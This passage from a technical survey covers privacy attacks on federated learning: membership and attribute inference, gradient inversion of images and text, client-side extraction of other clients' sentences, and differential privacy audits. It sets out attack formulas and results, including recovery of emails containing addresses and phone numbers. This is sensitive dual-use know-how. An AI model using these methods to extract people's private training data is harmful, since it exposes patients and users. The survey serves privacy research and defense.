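|---|---|
| Record | Did the model train on this particular scan? |
| Person | Did the model train on any of this patient's data? |
| Client | Did this hospital or phone take part? |

When the clients are phones with one owner each, each client corresponds to one person. In a consortium of hospitals, a patient may have records at several of them, and an attacker interested in the patient may not have an exact copy of any of those records. Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, define membership for this case by comparing two federations that are identical except that one includes the person's data, regardless of which clients hold it.

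One experiment tested a membership attack on handwriting from 3,500 people, half of whom were members. Each member's images, about 140 on average, were spread over 16 clients. The model trained on half of these images, and the attacker used only samples from the other half. The attack counts how many of a person's images the model predicts with a low loss. It correctly determined membership for 82% of people. Knowing the true status of five to ten people was enough to set a good threshold. Federated training exposed people about as much as training on all the data in one place.

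The same attack failed on Shakespeare's plays, where each character counted as a person and the model predicted the next letter. The attack's accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. The model's loss was almost identical for characters inside and outside the training data, probably because they all use letters in similar ways.

Suri and colleagues mainly report the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate (TPR). The handwriting attack scored 0.83. When half the people are members, an attacker who labels everyone a member scores 0.67, so an F1 of 0.67 is not evidence of leakage.

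A server may also try to identify which client held a record, which *Source Inference Attacks* (2023) calls source inference. The server computes the record's loss on each client's model and picks the client whose model gives the lowest loss. This should work better when clients train for longer between rounds, because the models then fit their own clients' data more closely.

The NIST exercise included a task of this kind. For each of 73 soybean records, the attacker had to name the client that had trained on it or answer that none had. De Carvalho Bertoli's attack on the unprotected models was right 53% of the time, while random answers would be right about 26% of the time. The paper compares the result with the 53% to 60% accuracy typical of other membership attacks, which is misleading because random guessing is right 50% of the time in those tests.

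### What many rounds reveal

A server or client can infer membership by tracking how a record's score changes from round to round, which *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) calls a trend-based attack. Without secure aggregation, the server can track each client's model separately. A client sees only the shared model, so with three or more clients it can learn that another client held a record but not which one.

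Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez track gradients. For a record $x$ with label $y$ and the model $M_t$ from round $t$, their attack computes

$$R(M_t, x) = \left\| \nabla_{W^*} \mathcal{L}(M_t(x), y) \right\|$$

where $W^*$ are the parameters of the model's last layer. The number is small when the model already fits the record well. Ten rounds give ten numbers per record. The attacker also trains a shadow model during the same rounds on data it knows, and fits a simple classifier that separates the patterns of members from those of non-members.

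They tested the attack on federations of three clients. In the image test, each client held 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-100 and trained for ten rounds, with five passes over its data in each. The test on shopping records, Purchase100, ran for 20 rounds. The AUCs are averages over at least ten runs:

| Attacker | CIFAR-100 | Purchase100 |
|---|---|---|
| Server that only observes | 0.95 | 0.73 |
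| Server that interferes with training | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Client that only observes | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The server's better view helped a lot on images but hardly at all on shopping records. One suggested explanation is that large image models retain more information about individual records.

The paper doesn't give the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. On CIFAR-100, the observing server found 95% of members with a precision of 85%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 17%. If only 1% of candidates were members, precision would fall to about 5%. The attack may still identify some records with near certainty at a stricter threshold, but an AUC of 0.95 isn't enough to show that it does.

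The experiment also doesn't show how much the attacker gained by watching every round, because it doesn't include a version of the attack that uses only the last round. Suri and colleagues did make this comparison, and found that an attack that counted the rounds in which the loss on a person's data fell was only slightly better than the attack on the final model.

In a small consortium, a server can watch every client in every round. On phones, it would have to pick the same client again and again. Zheng and Li, in *CMI*, consider a server that picks each client with a probability of $p = 0.1$ in each of $R = 100$ rounds. The chance of picking one given client every time is $10^{-100}$, so a client that took part in every round would know that something was wrong. They propose a limit two standard deviations above the average:

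$$Rp + 2\sqrt{Rp(1-p)} = 10 + 6 = 16 \text{ rounds}$$

An honest server would pick about 4% of clients for 16 or more rounds (the paper's approximation gives 2%), so being picked for 16 rounds would not look suspicious.

Attackers who interfere with training can make a model leak more than those who only observe. In *Find a Scapegoat* (2025), a passive attacker inferred membership in the Texas100 hospital records with 64% accuracy, while the paper's active attacker reached 90%. Gomes, Mendes and Vilela note in *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning* that active attacks don't depend on overfitting, so a model that performs as well on new data as on its training data may still be exposed. A test with a passive attacker is therefore a poor measure of leakage when the clients don't trust the server.

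### Masking by other clients

If an attack on the shared model fails, the other clients' updates may have hidden the target's, or the record may be hard to detect even without them. Arroyo Galende, Apellániz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Privacy*, measure the two separately. Let $u$ be the target client's weighted update and $B$ the sum of everyone else's. Their measure of how much of the client's signal survives is

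$$\text{SUR} = \frac{\|u\|}{\|u + B\|}$$

and they require it to exceed 0.1. If $K$ clients send updates of equal length, the ratio is $1/K$ when all the updates point the same way and $1/\sqrt{K}$ when they are at right angles. With this threshold, a client is hidden once the federation has ten members in the first case and 100 in the second.

They then test whether adding the client's update to everyone else's improves the model's fit to the client's own data. If $\ell(x; W)$ measures how well a model with parameters $W$ fits record $x$, and $W_t$ is the shared model at the start of the round, they average

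$$\phi\bigl(\ell(x;\, W_t + B + u) - \ell(x;\, W_t + B)\bigr), \qquad \phi(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} - \frac{1}{2}$$

over the client's records. A positive average means that the update has left a trace of the client's data.

In the experiment, five clients trained an image-generating model on up to 2,000 medical images for 20 rounds. The risk indicator is the share of cases that pass both tests. It fell from 1 to 0 by the middle of training when clients held similar mixes of images, but stayed at 1 throughout when each client held images with different labels. The signal survived in every round of both scenarios, so averaging over five clients did not hide anyone, and the difference between the scenarios came entirely from the second test.

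An indicator of 1 does not mean that an attacker could identify every record. The indicator assumes a worst case in which the attacker knows $u$ and $B$ separately. The fit is also measured only on the client's training records, not on similar images that the client didn't use. A client that holds a single type of image will improve the model's fit to all images of that type, including those it didn't train on.

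### Recognising the hospital instead of the patient

The membership game is fair only if members and non-members come from the same population, a rule that is easy to break with federated data. If a tester takes members from hospital A and non-members from hospital B, for example, an attack could get a perfect score by labeling anyone who looks like a patient of hospital A as a member. But it would also mislabel every patient of hospital A whose data were not used in training.

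van Dartel, Damie and Hahn (2025), in *Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in heterogeneous-data setups*, measured the size of this error with heart disease records from four hospitals. The target model and the attacker used data from different hospitals. Half the test records were members, and the researchers varied where the non-members came from:

| Share of non-members from a third population | Attack accuracy |
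|---|---|
| None (all from the target's own hospital) | 47.75% |
| 25% | 60.71% |
| 50% | 57.78% |
| 75% | 70.24% |
| All | 91.23% |

The same attack went from chance-level performance to apparent success because the non-members changed. An operator who saw only the last row might adopt a defence against an attack that can't identify any patient.

Differences between clients can also make an attack look weaker. Van Dartel and colleagues' attack on records of Portuguese students was 57% accurate when the attacker's data resembled the target's, and 50% when the two came from different schools. *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (2021) reports that attacks on federated models trained on brain scans also succeeded less often when clients held different amounts and kinds of data.

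A tester can check for the error by trying to separate members from non-members without using the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that this should give an AUC of 0.5, and that a higher AUC means the two datasets differ. *FiMMIA* (2025) applied such a check to recent text and image benchmarks, and most of them failed. A benchmark that passes may still have the error, because two datasets that look alike on average can have different outliers, and a few outliers can determine the TPR at a low FPR.

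The safest way to get non-members is for each client to set aside a random sample of its own records before training. An outsider usually can't arrange this, but the operator of a federation can ask its clients to do it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that without non-members from the right population, nobody can evaluate how well an attack works in practice.

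The rule is different when the unit is a person, because the aim of the attack is then to recognise someone's handwriting from images outside the training data. The test is fair as long as the people inside and outside the training data come from the same population, as when Suri and colleagues split a single collection of writers in two.

### Inferring a hidden attribute

In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a record and tries to work out a missing sensitive value, such as whether a patient smokes. (Recovering whole records from updates is a separate attack.) Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, studied models that predict a number. Their attacker knows the true answer $y$ and the public attributes $x^p$, tries each possible value $s$ of the hidden attribute, and keeps the one with the lowest loss:

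$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_s \; \ell\bigl(\theta, (x^p, s, y)\bigr)$$

Suppose a model predicts that a person with certain public attributes earns 50,000 dollars if female and 60,000 if male. If the person earns 58,000, the attacker infers that he is a man. This works when the model's errors are small compared with the effect of the attribute. For linear regression with a yes-or-no attribute, Diana and colleagues prove that the attack's accuracy is at least

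$$1 - \frac{4E}{\theta_s^2}$$

where $E$ is the mean squared error on the client's data and $\theta_s$ is the attribute's effect on the prediction. With an effect of 10,000 dollars and a root-mean-square error of 2,000, at least 84% of the inferences are correct. With an error of 5,000, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

A model fitted to one client's data has smaller errors on that data than the shared model does. The attacker therefore tries to obtain the client's own model. A passive attacker uses the last model that the client sent, while an active server manipulates extra rounds to get one that fits even more closely. Diana and colleagues compared both with an earlier attack based on gradients:

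| Attack | Gender, 10 clients in Louisiana | Gender, 51 clients across the US | Smoking, 2 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based, passive | 60.4% | 55.0% | 87.3% |
| Client's last model, passive | 75.3% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Client's own model, active for 50 rounds | 94.3% | 78.1% | 96.8% |

In the Louisiana data, every attack became more accurate as the clients' data differed more. The passive attack did slightly worse than the gradient-based one when clients had similar data, and over 20 points better when their data differed most. In the US data, clients with fewer records were more exposed, because a model overfits a small dataset more easily.

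However, the way the Louisiana data was divided also strengthened the link between gender and income within each client, which makes gender easier to guess with or without the model. Gomes and colleagues say that testers should compare attribute inference with imputation, which fills in the missing value from known relationships without using the model. Only the improvement over imputation is leakage from the model. If a fifth of patients smoke, always guessing "non-smoker" is right 80% of the time. In the smoking test, the attacker also knew each person's medical charges, and if smokers have much higher charges, a guess based on them would be right even more often. The model may then have contributed only a small part of the 95.9%.

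Diana and colleagues compare their attacks with other attacks rather than with imputation, so their figures don't directly measure leakage. The rise from 75.3% to 94.3% in Louisiana is better evidence, because the population statistics stayed the same and only the attacker's access to the client's model changed. Even this gain could come partly from a pattern in the client's data, such as most of its high earners being men, rather than from the model memorizing individual records. Running the attack on records the client had set aside from training would help separate the two.

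Their early results for classification show that an attack can rely only on a general pattern. When the model predicted only whether someone's income was high or low, the attack inferred "man" from a high income and "woman" from a low one, regardless of the other information it had about the person.

Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez's test of attribute inference has a more extreme version of the same problem. Their attacker inferred with 90% accuracy whether the cell area in a breast cancer record was large or small. But the attacker already knew the other 29 measurements, including the radius and perimeter, from which anyone could estimate the area without the model.

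## How much training data can be reconstructed from model updates?

Gradient inversion tries to reconstruct whole training records from the updates that clients computed on them. An attacker may recover every record exactly or nothing recognisable, depending on the model and how many records were used to compute the update.

### Why a gradient contains its inputs

The simplest case is a linear layer at the start of a network. Neuron $j$ multiplies the input $x$ by its weights $w_j$, adds a number $b_j$ called the bias, and passes on the result $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$ only if it is positive. Let $c_j$ be the rate at which the loss changes with $z_j$. For one record, the gradients are

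$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_j} = c_j\,x \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_j} = c_j$$

so dividing the first by the second gives $x$ exactly. Suppose an image has three pixels, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and $c_j$ is −0.4. The client sends a weight gradient of (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20) and a bias gradient of −0.4, and the division returns the three pixels.

A client usually computes its gradient on a batch of several records. If a second image (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) also activates the neuron, with a $c_j$ of −0.1, the weight gradients add up to (−0.16, −0.37, −0.25) and the bias gradients to −0.5. Dividing the first sum by the second gives (0.32, 0.74, 0.50), a blend of 80% of the first image and 20% of the second. If only one record activates a neuron, an attacker can still recover that record exactly, however large the batch is.

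Most image models start with other kinds of layers, where this division doesn't work. Zhu and colleagues found a more general method in 2019. The attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradient that the noise would produce, and adjusts the noise until its gradient matches the client's. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues made this work on larger images and deeper networks by comparing only the directions of the gradients and penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. If $g^*$ is the client's gradient and $g(x)$ the gradient of a guess $x$, the attacker looks for the guess that makes this quantity as small as possible:

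$$1 - \cos\bigl(\text{angle between } g(x) \text{ and } g^*\bigr) + \lambda\,\text{TV}(x)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. TV is the penalty, and $\lambda$ is its weight. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers still use essentially the same objective.

Text is harder to reconstruct this way, because an attacker can't change a word slightly to see whether the match improves. Early text attacks recovered only short passages, and only approximately. *DAGER* (2024) was the first attack to recover whole batches of text exactly.

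### Scoring a reconstruction

Researchers score reconstructed images by similarity, and reconstructed text by the words it shares with the original.

| Metric | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Pixel-by-pixel error, on a logarithmic scale (higher is closer) | A slightly shifted copy scores badly even if anyone could recognise it |
| SSIM | Similarity of local brightness, contrast and structure (1 is identical) | Matching colours can raise the score when no object is visible |
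| LPIPS | Distance between the features that a trained neural network finds in the two images (lower is closer) | Details that the network ignores |
| ROUGE and BLEU | Overlap in words or short word sequences | Whether the recovered words are sensitive |
| Exact recovery | Share of original sentences reproduced with every token correct | A sentence with one missing token counts as a failure |
| Precision | Share of the attacker's output that is correct | How much of the data the attacker failed to find |

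A token is a word or part of a word. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is $-10\log_{10}$ of the mean squared error, so a score of 20 means a typical error of 0.1 per pixel.

SSIM can give a worse reconstruction a higher score than a better one. In Valadi and colleagues' tests, recognisable reconstructions of small photographs scored 0.054, while a reconstruction of a larger photograph that showed only faint traces of colour scored 0.343. The researchers therefore also judged the images by eye.

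Word overlap has a similar weakness. Suppose the original sentence is "we saw Anna Berg today and she tested positive for hepatitis". One attack returns "Anna Berg hepatitis". Another returns "we saw Tom Hill today and she tested positive for asthma". ROUGE-2 measures shared word pairs as

$$\text{ROUGE-2} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared pairs}}{\text{pairs in the original} + \text{pairs in the reconstruction}}$$

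The first attack reveals the patient and the diagnosis but shares only one pair, so it scores 2/(10 + 2) = 0.17. The second gets the patient and the diagnosis wrong but scores 12/(10 + 10) = 0.60 because it shares six pairs. Exact recovery is zero for both attacks. A tester who cares about names or diagnoses has to count those separately.

High similarity is not always evidence of leakage either. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested an attack that uses an image generator pretrained on similar pictures. Even when they replaced the client's gradient with random noise, the attack produced images of the right kind of object, as long as the attacker knew the label. The content came from the generator, just as a missing attribute can come from population statistics.

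Precision matters because an attacker doesn't have the original data to compare with. If only 10 of 20 recovered sentences appear in the training data, the attacker can't tell which 10.

### Images, batch sizes and local steps

Guo and colleagues systematically tested image inversion on 64 images from each of several datasets. When the server only observed, larger batches, higher resolution, deeper networks and better-trained models made gradient matching less successful. Network depth could matter more than batch size, since reconstructions from a 50-layer network with one image per batch were worse than those from an 18-layer network with 64.

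Images are also harder to reconstruct when they share a label. For four small photographs, the average SSIM was 0.74 when the labels differed and 0.41 when all four were the same. Images of the same class produce similar gradients, which are hard to separate. A hospital that holds mostly one diagnosis may therefore be less exposed to this attack than its batch size suggests.

Guo and colleagues also tested FedAvg. The attacker can simulate the client's local steps if it knows the learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. These are the SSIM scores for local batches of 16 small photographs:

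| Passes over the local data | Attacker knows the settings | Attacker guesses the settings | Attacker treats the update as one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

In the table, going from one pass to five gave no extra protection when the attacker knew the settings. The server usually knows them because it often chooses them. These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that FedAvg itself resists this kind of attack.

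Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker more help, but the attack still mostly failed. The attacking server knew the labels, and in the main tests it received a gradient computed on a single image in a single step. They tested five modern image classifiers at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. Only Swin-T produced a partly recognisable reconstruction, and even that became noise when the batch contained two images. The attack failed completely on three object detectors, which find and label several objects in a picture, when clients trained them in the normal way.

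Small design choices changed the outcome. In an older 18-layer network, the attack worked when each block normalised its values before the main calculation and failed when the block normalised them afterwards. The resistant version became vulnerable when clients normalised with fixed values instead of values from the current batch. An operator therefore can't judge a model's safety by its name or size alone.

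An attack may fail because the gradient lacks the information or because the search doesn't find the image. To help distinguish these causes, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps from random noise to the true image. At each step, they checked whether any of ten random moves of the same length would have improved the gradient match more than the step toward the true image. For the three detectors in normal training, a random move did better in 88% to 97% of cases on average, so the gradient match gave the search almost no guidance toward the true image. But the check isn't conclusive, because two classifiers that passed it still resisted the attack, and at 224 by 224 pixels its results didn't distinguish vulnerable models from resistant ones.

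Valadi and colleagues tested one target image per setting. They excluded attackers with image generators or other learned knowledge of what the data looks like, though such knowledge can make attacks much stronger. They also warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low-resolution images, as did the set-ups they found vulnerable.

### Fully connected models and servers that cheat

An attacker can exactly recover large batches when the first layer is fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives the whole input. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends the division trick with a step called peeling. Suppose one neuron responds only to record A and another to both A and B. The attacker recovers A from the first neuron, computes A's gradient on its own copy of the model, and subtracts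 it from the total, which leaves only B's contribution on the second neuron. Each recovered record can expose others in the same way.

They tested a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons and a single FedSGD gradient. A server that only observed is compared here with one that first adjusted the biases, using a batch of similar data, so that more neurons would respond to few records:

| CIFAR-10 photographs in the batch | Recovered by an observing server | Recovered by a cheating server |
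|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.4% | 100% |
| 128 | 66.6% | 100% |
| 256 | 21.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 2.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that a passive server, which only observes updates, can recover 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128. That holds for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but with batches of 128 the server recovered only 67% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. The passive tests also used a network with random starting weights, so the results apply better to the beginning of training than to the end.

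Peeling recovers unusual records first, because they activate neurons that ordinary records do not. In one batch of 256 images, it recovered 61 before stalling, and the first ones it found were unusually dark. An average recovery rate of 24% therefore understates the risk to someone whose record is unusual.

Most modern image models don't start with a fully connected layer, so these results contradict Valadi and colleagues' less than they seem to. Models for tabular data often do start with one, and on motion measurements from smartphones, the observing server recovered complete batches of 64. A Swedish pilot project that predicted hospital readmissions after heart failure also used tabular data. Valadi and colleagues report that the two healthcare providers did not extend the project after the privacy regulator warned that gradient inversion might expose patients.

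A server can modify any network by adding a fully connected layer. In Guo and colleagues' test, an attack that did this recovered 60 or 61 images exactly from a batch of 64, at both low and high resolution. A different manipulation shrinks the gradients of all but one record almost to zero, so batch size does not matter.

Guo and colleagues call such attacks impractical because clients can easily detect the changes to the model, but this protects only clients that check. A hospital could compare the model it receives with an agreed design, but a phone's owner is unlikely to. If an attacker changes only the biases, the design stays the same, so a client would have to inspect the parameter values.

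### Exact text and the token limit

*DAGER* attacks transformers, the networks behind current language models, and needs only a server that observes. A transformer represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's hidden dimension. If the rows of $Z$ are the vectors of the tokens in a batch, the gradient of one set of weights in the first attention layer is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W^Q} = Z^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}$$

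where $Q$ is the output that those weights produce. Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors, so the columns show the attacker which directions those vectors span. Two vectors in three-dimensional space span a plane, and a randomly chosen third vector almost never lies in it. In the same way, the attacker can test every token in the vocabulary and keep those whose vectors lie in the span. It then builds sentences one token at a time, using the second layer's gradient to reject wrong continuations.

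The test fails when the batch contains about as many tokens as the model has dimensions, because the vectors then span the whole space and every token passes. The effect is abrupt. These are ROUGE-1 scores, which measure shared single words, for batches of film reviews:

| Model | Hidden dimension | 16 reviews | 32 reviews | 64 reviews | 128 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
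| Llama-2 7B | 4,096 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

The larger model exposes more text because its token limit is higher. Models that read a whole sentence at once, such as BERT, are harder to attack this way because the attacker can't check a sentence one token at a time. With eight reviews per batch, *DAGER* scored 37 on BERT.

Local training gave little protection against text reconstruction. When GPT-2 trained on 16 reviews in batches of four, the reconstruction score was still 95 after ten passes over the data and 96 after 20. A learning rate five times higher reduced the score to 84. Image inversion and text inversion therefore need separate assessments, even in the same federation.

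The second US cancer network described earlier shares only adapters, but that does not solve the problem either. *DAGER* scored 94 to 95 on Llama-2 with LoRA, a common type of adapter. *MineGrad* (2026) reports near-perfect word overlap from LoRA gradients in a test with 100 users, even with adapters much smaller than those in the *DAGER* test. For images, Guo and colleagues found that attacks on LoRA worked at low resolution but failed at high resolution.

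*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) argues that researchers had underestimated the threat to language models because it was still unclear how far the threat extended in practice. *SOMP* (2026) aims to separate the sentences in an aggregated gradient, and reports that it improves on earlier attacks most for long texts and large batches.

### What one client can recover from the others

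These text attacks assume that the attacker is the server. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, showed that an ordinary client can also recover other clients' sentences word for word. The client follows the protocol and needs only two successive shared models, $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$. If the server averages the gradients of $c$ clients and takes a step of size $\eta$, the attacker can compute the average gradient $G$ and then remove its own gradient, $g_{\text{own}}$:

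$$G = \frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t+1}}{\eta} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{c\,G - g_{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

The result, $R$, is the average gradient of all the other clients. Suppose a parameter goes from 2.0 to 1.9 with a step size of 0.1, so $G$ is 1.0. If there are four clients and the attacker's own gradient was 2.5, the other three averaged (4.0 − 2.5)/3 = 0.5. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this calculation, because the attacker doesn't need to see any other client's individual update.

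The attacker first identifies which tokens the others used. It can do this because in many models, as in McMahan and colleagues' word-list example, only the input weights of tokens in the training data have a non-zero gradient. Next, it assembles these tokens into candidate sentences, using the gradient and the language model's estimates of which text is fluent. It computes the gradient each candidate would have produced and checks whether this matches $R$ at the same scale for several of the sentence's tokens. It then subtracts the sentences that pass and searches again. In one test with 128 sentences, the first search found 51, and searching again after subtraction found another 49.

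Shrikanth and colleagues describe the difficulty of an attack by the ratio of tokens in the aggregate to the model's hidden dimension:

$$\frac{C}{d} = \frac{\text{clients} \times \text{sentences per client} \times \text{tokens per sentence}}{\text{hidden dimension}}$$

*DAGER*'s test stops working at a ratio of about one. At a ratio of four, the new attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly. The only one of the paper's main configurations with that ratio is GPT-J-6B with 16 clients, each holding 64 sentences of up to 16 tokens. In that configuration, 80.2% would be about 820 private sentences from a single round.

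Recovery declines as the aggregate grows. For Pythia-160M, a small model with a hidden dimension of 768, the share of sentences recovered exactly was:

| Sentences in the aggregate, up to 16 tokens each | Tokens ÷ hidden dimension | Film reviews | Emails | Medical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.7 | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| 512 | 10.7 | 8% | 9% | 15% |

How the sentences are divided among clients makes little difference to how much the attack recovers. With 512 film-review sentences of up to eight tokens, it recovered 43% when 64 clients held eight each and 41% when four clients held 128 each. Adding clients therefore protects people only because it adds text. If three other hospitals each contribute 32 sentences of 16 tokens to a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, the ratio of their tokens to the hidden dimension is 0.4, well within the range where the attack works. A thousand phones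 with 20 such sentences each would raise the ratio to 78.

The ratio is only a rough guide. In a test with 32 emails, the attack recovered all of them at lengths of up to 48 tokens, but recovery fell sharply at 96 tokens, where the ratio was four, the same as in the GPT-J test that gave the 80.2% result. According to the paper's analysis, one reason is that the mathematical limit depends on the number of distinct tokens and the width of an inner layer, and tokens that recur in many contexts are harder to separate.

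### How far the client attack's claims hold

The attack accepted no false sentences in the tests that varied the number of clients and the batch size, which matches the 100% precision given in the abstract. But with longer emails, precision fell to 80% at 64 tokens and 66.7% at 96. An attacker targeting long documents would therefore have to expect up to a third of the accepted sentences to be wrong.

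The full attack also needs a parallel-residual model, in which two parts of each layer process the same input side by side. Pythia and GPT-J have this structure, but many other language models, including GPT-2 and Mistral, run the two parts one after the other. Across all tests on GPT-2, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 of about 2,200 sentences, and 38 of the 57 were exact. On Mistral-7B it recovered seven of 32 sentences. Models without the parallel structure are therefore also at risk, though the attack recovered a smaller share of their sentences.

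The claim that earlier attacks recover nothing exactly is partly due to the metric. When a model learns to predict the next token, *DAGER* can't recover the last token of a sentence, because the model never uses it to predict anything. A sentence recovered in full except for its final full stop therefore counts as zero exact recovery. *DAGER*'s own tests on this task gave ROUGE scores above 99 for small batches. Shrikanth and colleagues also report word overlap, and their attack still does better on that measure in almost every setting.

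When Shrikanth and colleagues removed the gradient from the search for candidates, the number of recovered sentences fell from 100 to zero, so guessing by the language model alone does not explain the result. Without the fluency score, the attack still recovered 48. The recovered emails include a home address, phone numbers and a mention of a doctor's appointment.

The paper calls the attacked method FedAvg, but in its threat model each client sends one gradient computed on the current shared model, which is FedSGD. It also reports that recovery stayed the same in 20 set-ups with different numbers of local steps and learning rates. When the server used FedAdam, which rescales each parameter's update separately, the attack recovered nothing. But the attack did not account for this rescaling, so a modified version might succeed.

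The attack recovered 100 of 128 sentences both with and without clipping, which limits the length of each gradient as norm bounding does for updates. Clipping shrinks a gradient but leaves its direction unchanged, and the attack estimates the scale of each sentence anyway.

Adding random noise to the gradients stopped exact recovery at every noise level tested. The attack accepts a sentence only if its gradient fits within a small tolerance, about half a per cent by default, so even a little noise can make true sentences fail the check. An attack with looser checks might still recover a name or part of a sentence from the noisy gradients. The paper doesn't report how much accuracy the model lost to the noise.

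## What do differential privacy and privacy audits say about exposure?

Random noise stopped the exact recovery of other clients' sentences in the tests described earlier, but a better attack might still have succeeded. Differential privacy uses noise to guarantee a limit on how much any attack can reveal, including attacks not yet invented. In an audit, a tester attacks the system and calculates the least it could be leaking.

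### Epsilon and delta

Let $A$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness. Let $D$ be a set of training data, and $D'$ the same data with one unit added or removed. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $R$ of possible outputs,

$$P[A(D) \in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in R] + \delta$$

With an epsilon of 1, the presence of one unit can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. That allowance can permit serious failures, because a procedure that published each person's record in full with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition even with an epsilon of zero. If $\delta$ were one in a million, the procedure would expose one person in every million on average, so $\delta$ should be well below one divided by the number of people.

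Record-level differential privacy hides whether one record, such as a scan, was in the data, while client-level privacy hides everything one client contributed. When the clients are phones, client-level privacy protects each phone's owner. In a hospital consortium, it hides a whole hospital's data, which is more than any patient needs, but record-level privacy may hide too little. If a patient has ten scans and the record-level guarantee has an epsilon of 1, the guarantee for the patient has an epsilon of 10, and $\delta$ grows even faster.

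### Clipping and noise

The usual client-level method is DP-FedAvg. The server first clips each update $\Delta_k$ to a length of at most $S$, as in norm bounding. It then adds random Gaussian noise to the sum and divides by the number of clients, $n$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{k} \text{clip}(\Delta_k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, z^2 S^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping limits how far one client can move the sum of updates, and the noise masks a shift of that size. The noise multiplier $z$ sets the strength of the guarantee. Each round a client joins reveals a little more about that client, so the total epsilon depends on how often it joins.

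The same noise does far more harm in a small federation. If a model has a million parameters and $z$ is 1, the noise in the average has a length of about $1{,}000\,S/n$. That is $0.2\,S$ with 5,000 phones and $200\,S$ with five hospitals, while the average of the honest updates is at most $S$ long in either case.

*Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that client-level noise made training diverge in an industrial federation with five members. The paper therefore tested differential privacy at record level, on hospital records held in one place. With an epsilon of 8, the model was 42% accurate and a simple membership attack had an AUC of 0.55, slightly better than guessing.

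### The limit on membership inference

Let $R$ be the set of models for which an attacker would answer "in". If $D$ contains the target and $D'$ does not, the two probabilities in the definition are the attack's true and false positive rates, so

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

Applying the definition to the answer "out" gives a second limit, $1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta$. The table shows the stricter of the two limits at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with $\delta$ small enough to ignore. The last column is for an attacker who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a given person is in the data.

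| Epsilon | True positive rate is at most | Attacker's certainty can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 69% |
| 5 | 15% | 94% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

The first limit passes 100% at an epsilon of 6.9, so a guarantee of 8 or 10 hardly restricts an attacker at this false positive rate. An attack may still fall far short of the limit, as the AUC of 0.55 suggests.

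The differential privacy limit holds for each unit separately, so it can't mask a few badly exposed people the way an average over many records can. But it covers only what the model learns from a person's own data, not general patterns such as the link between smoking and medical charges.

### Turning an attack into a measured epsilon

Rearranging the same inequality gives a lower bound on epsilon:

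$$\varepsilon \ge \ln \frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

The target in a privacy audit is usually a canary, an artificial record or client that the tester inserts. Suppose an attack detects the canary in 30% of the models trained with it and raises a false alarm in 3% of those trained without it. Epsilon is then at least ln 10, or about 2.3. An operator who had claimed an epsilon of 1 would have to look for a coding error or a wrong setting.

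Both rates are uncertain when the number of trials is limited. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), which audits user-level privacy, therefore uses the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate. As a result, the number of trials limits how large an epsilon an audit can establish. Suppose an attack is right in all of 2,000 trials, half of them with the canary. The 95% limits are 99.7% for the true positive rate and 0.3% for the false positive rate, so the tester can only conclude that epsilon is at least 5.8, even if the system has no protection at all.

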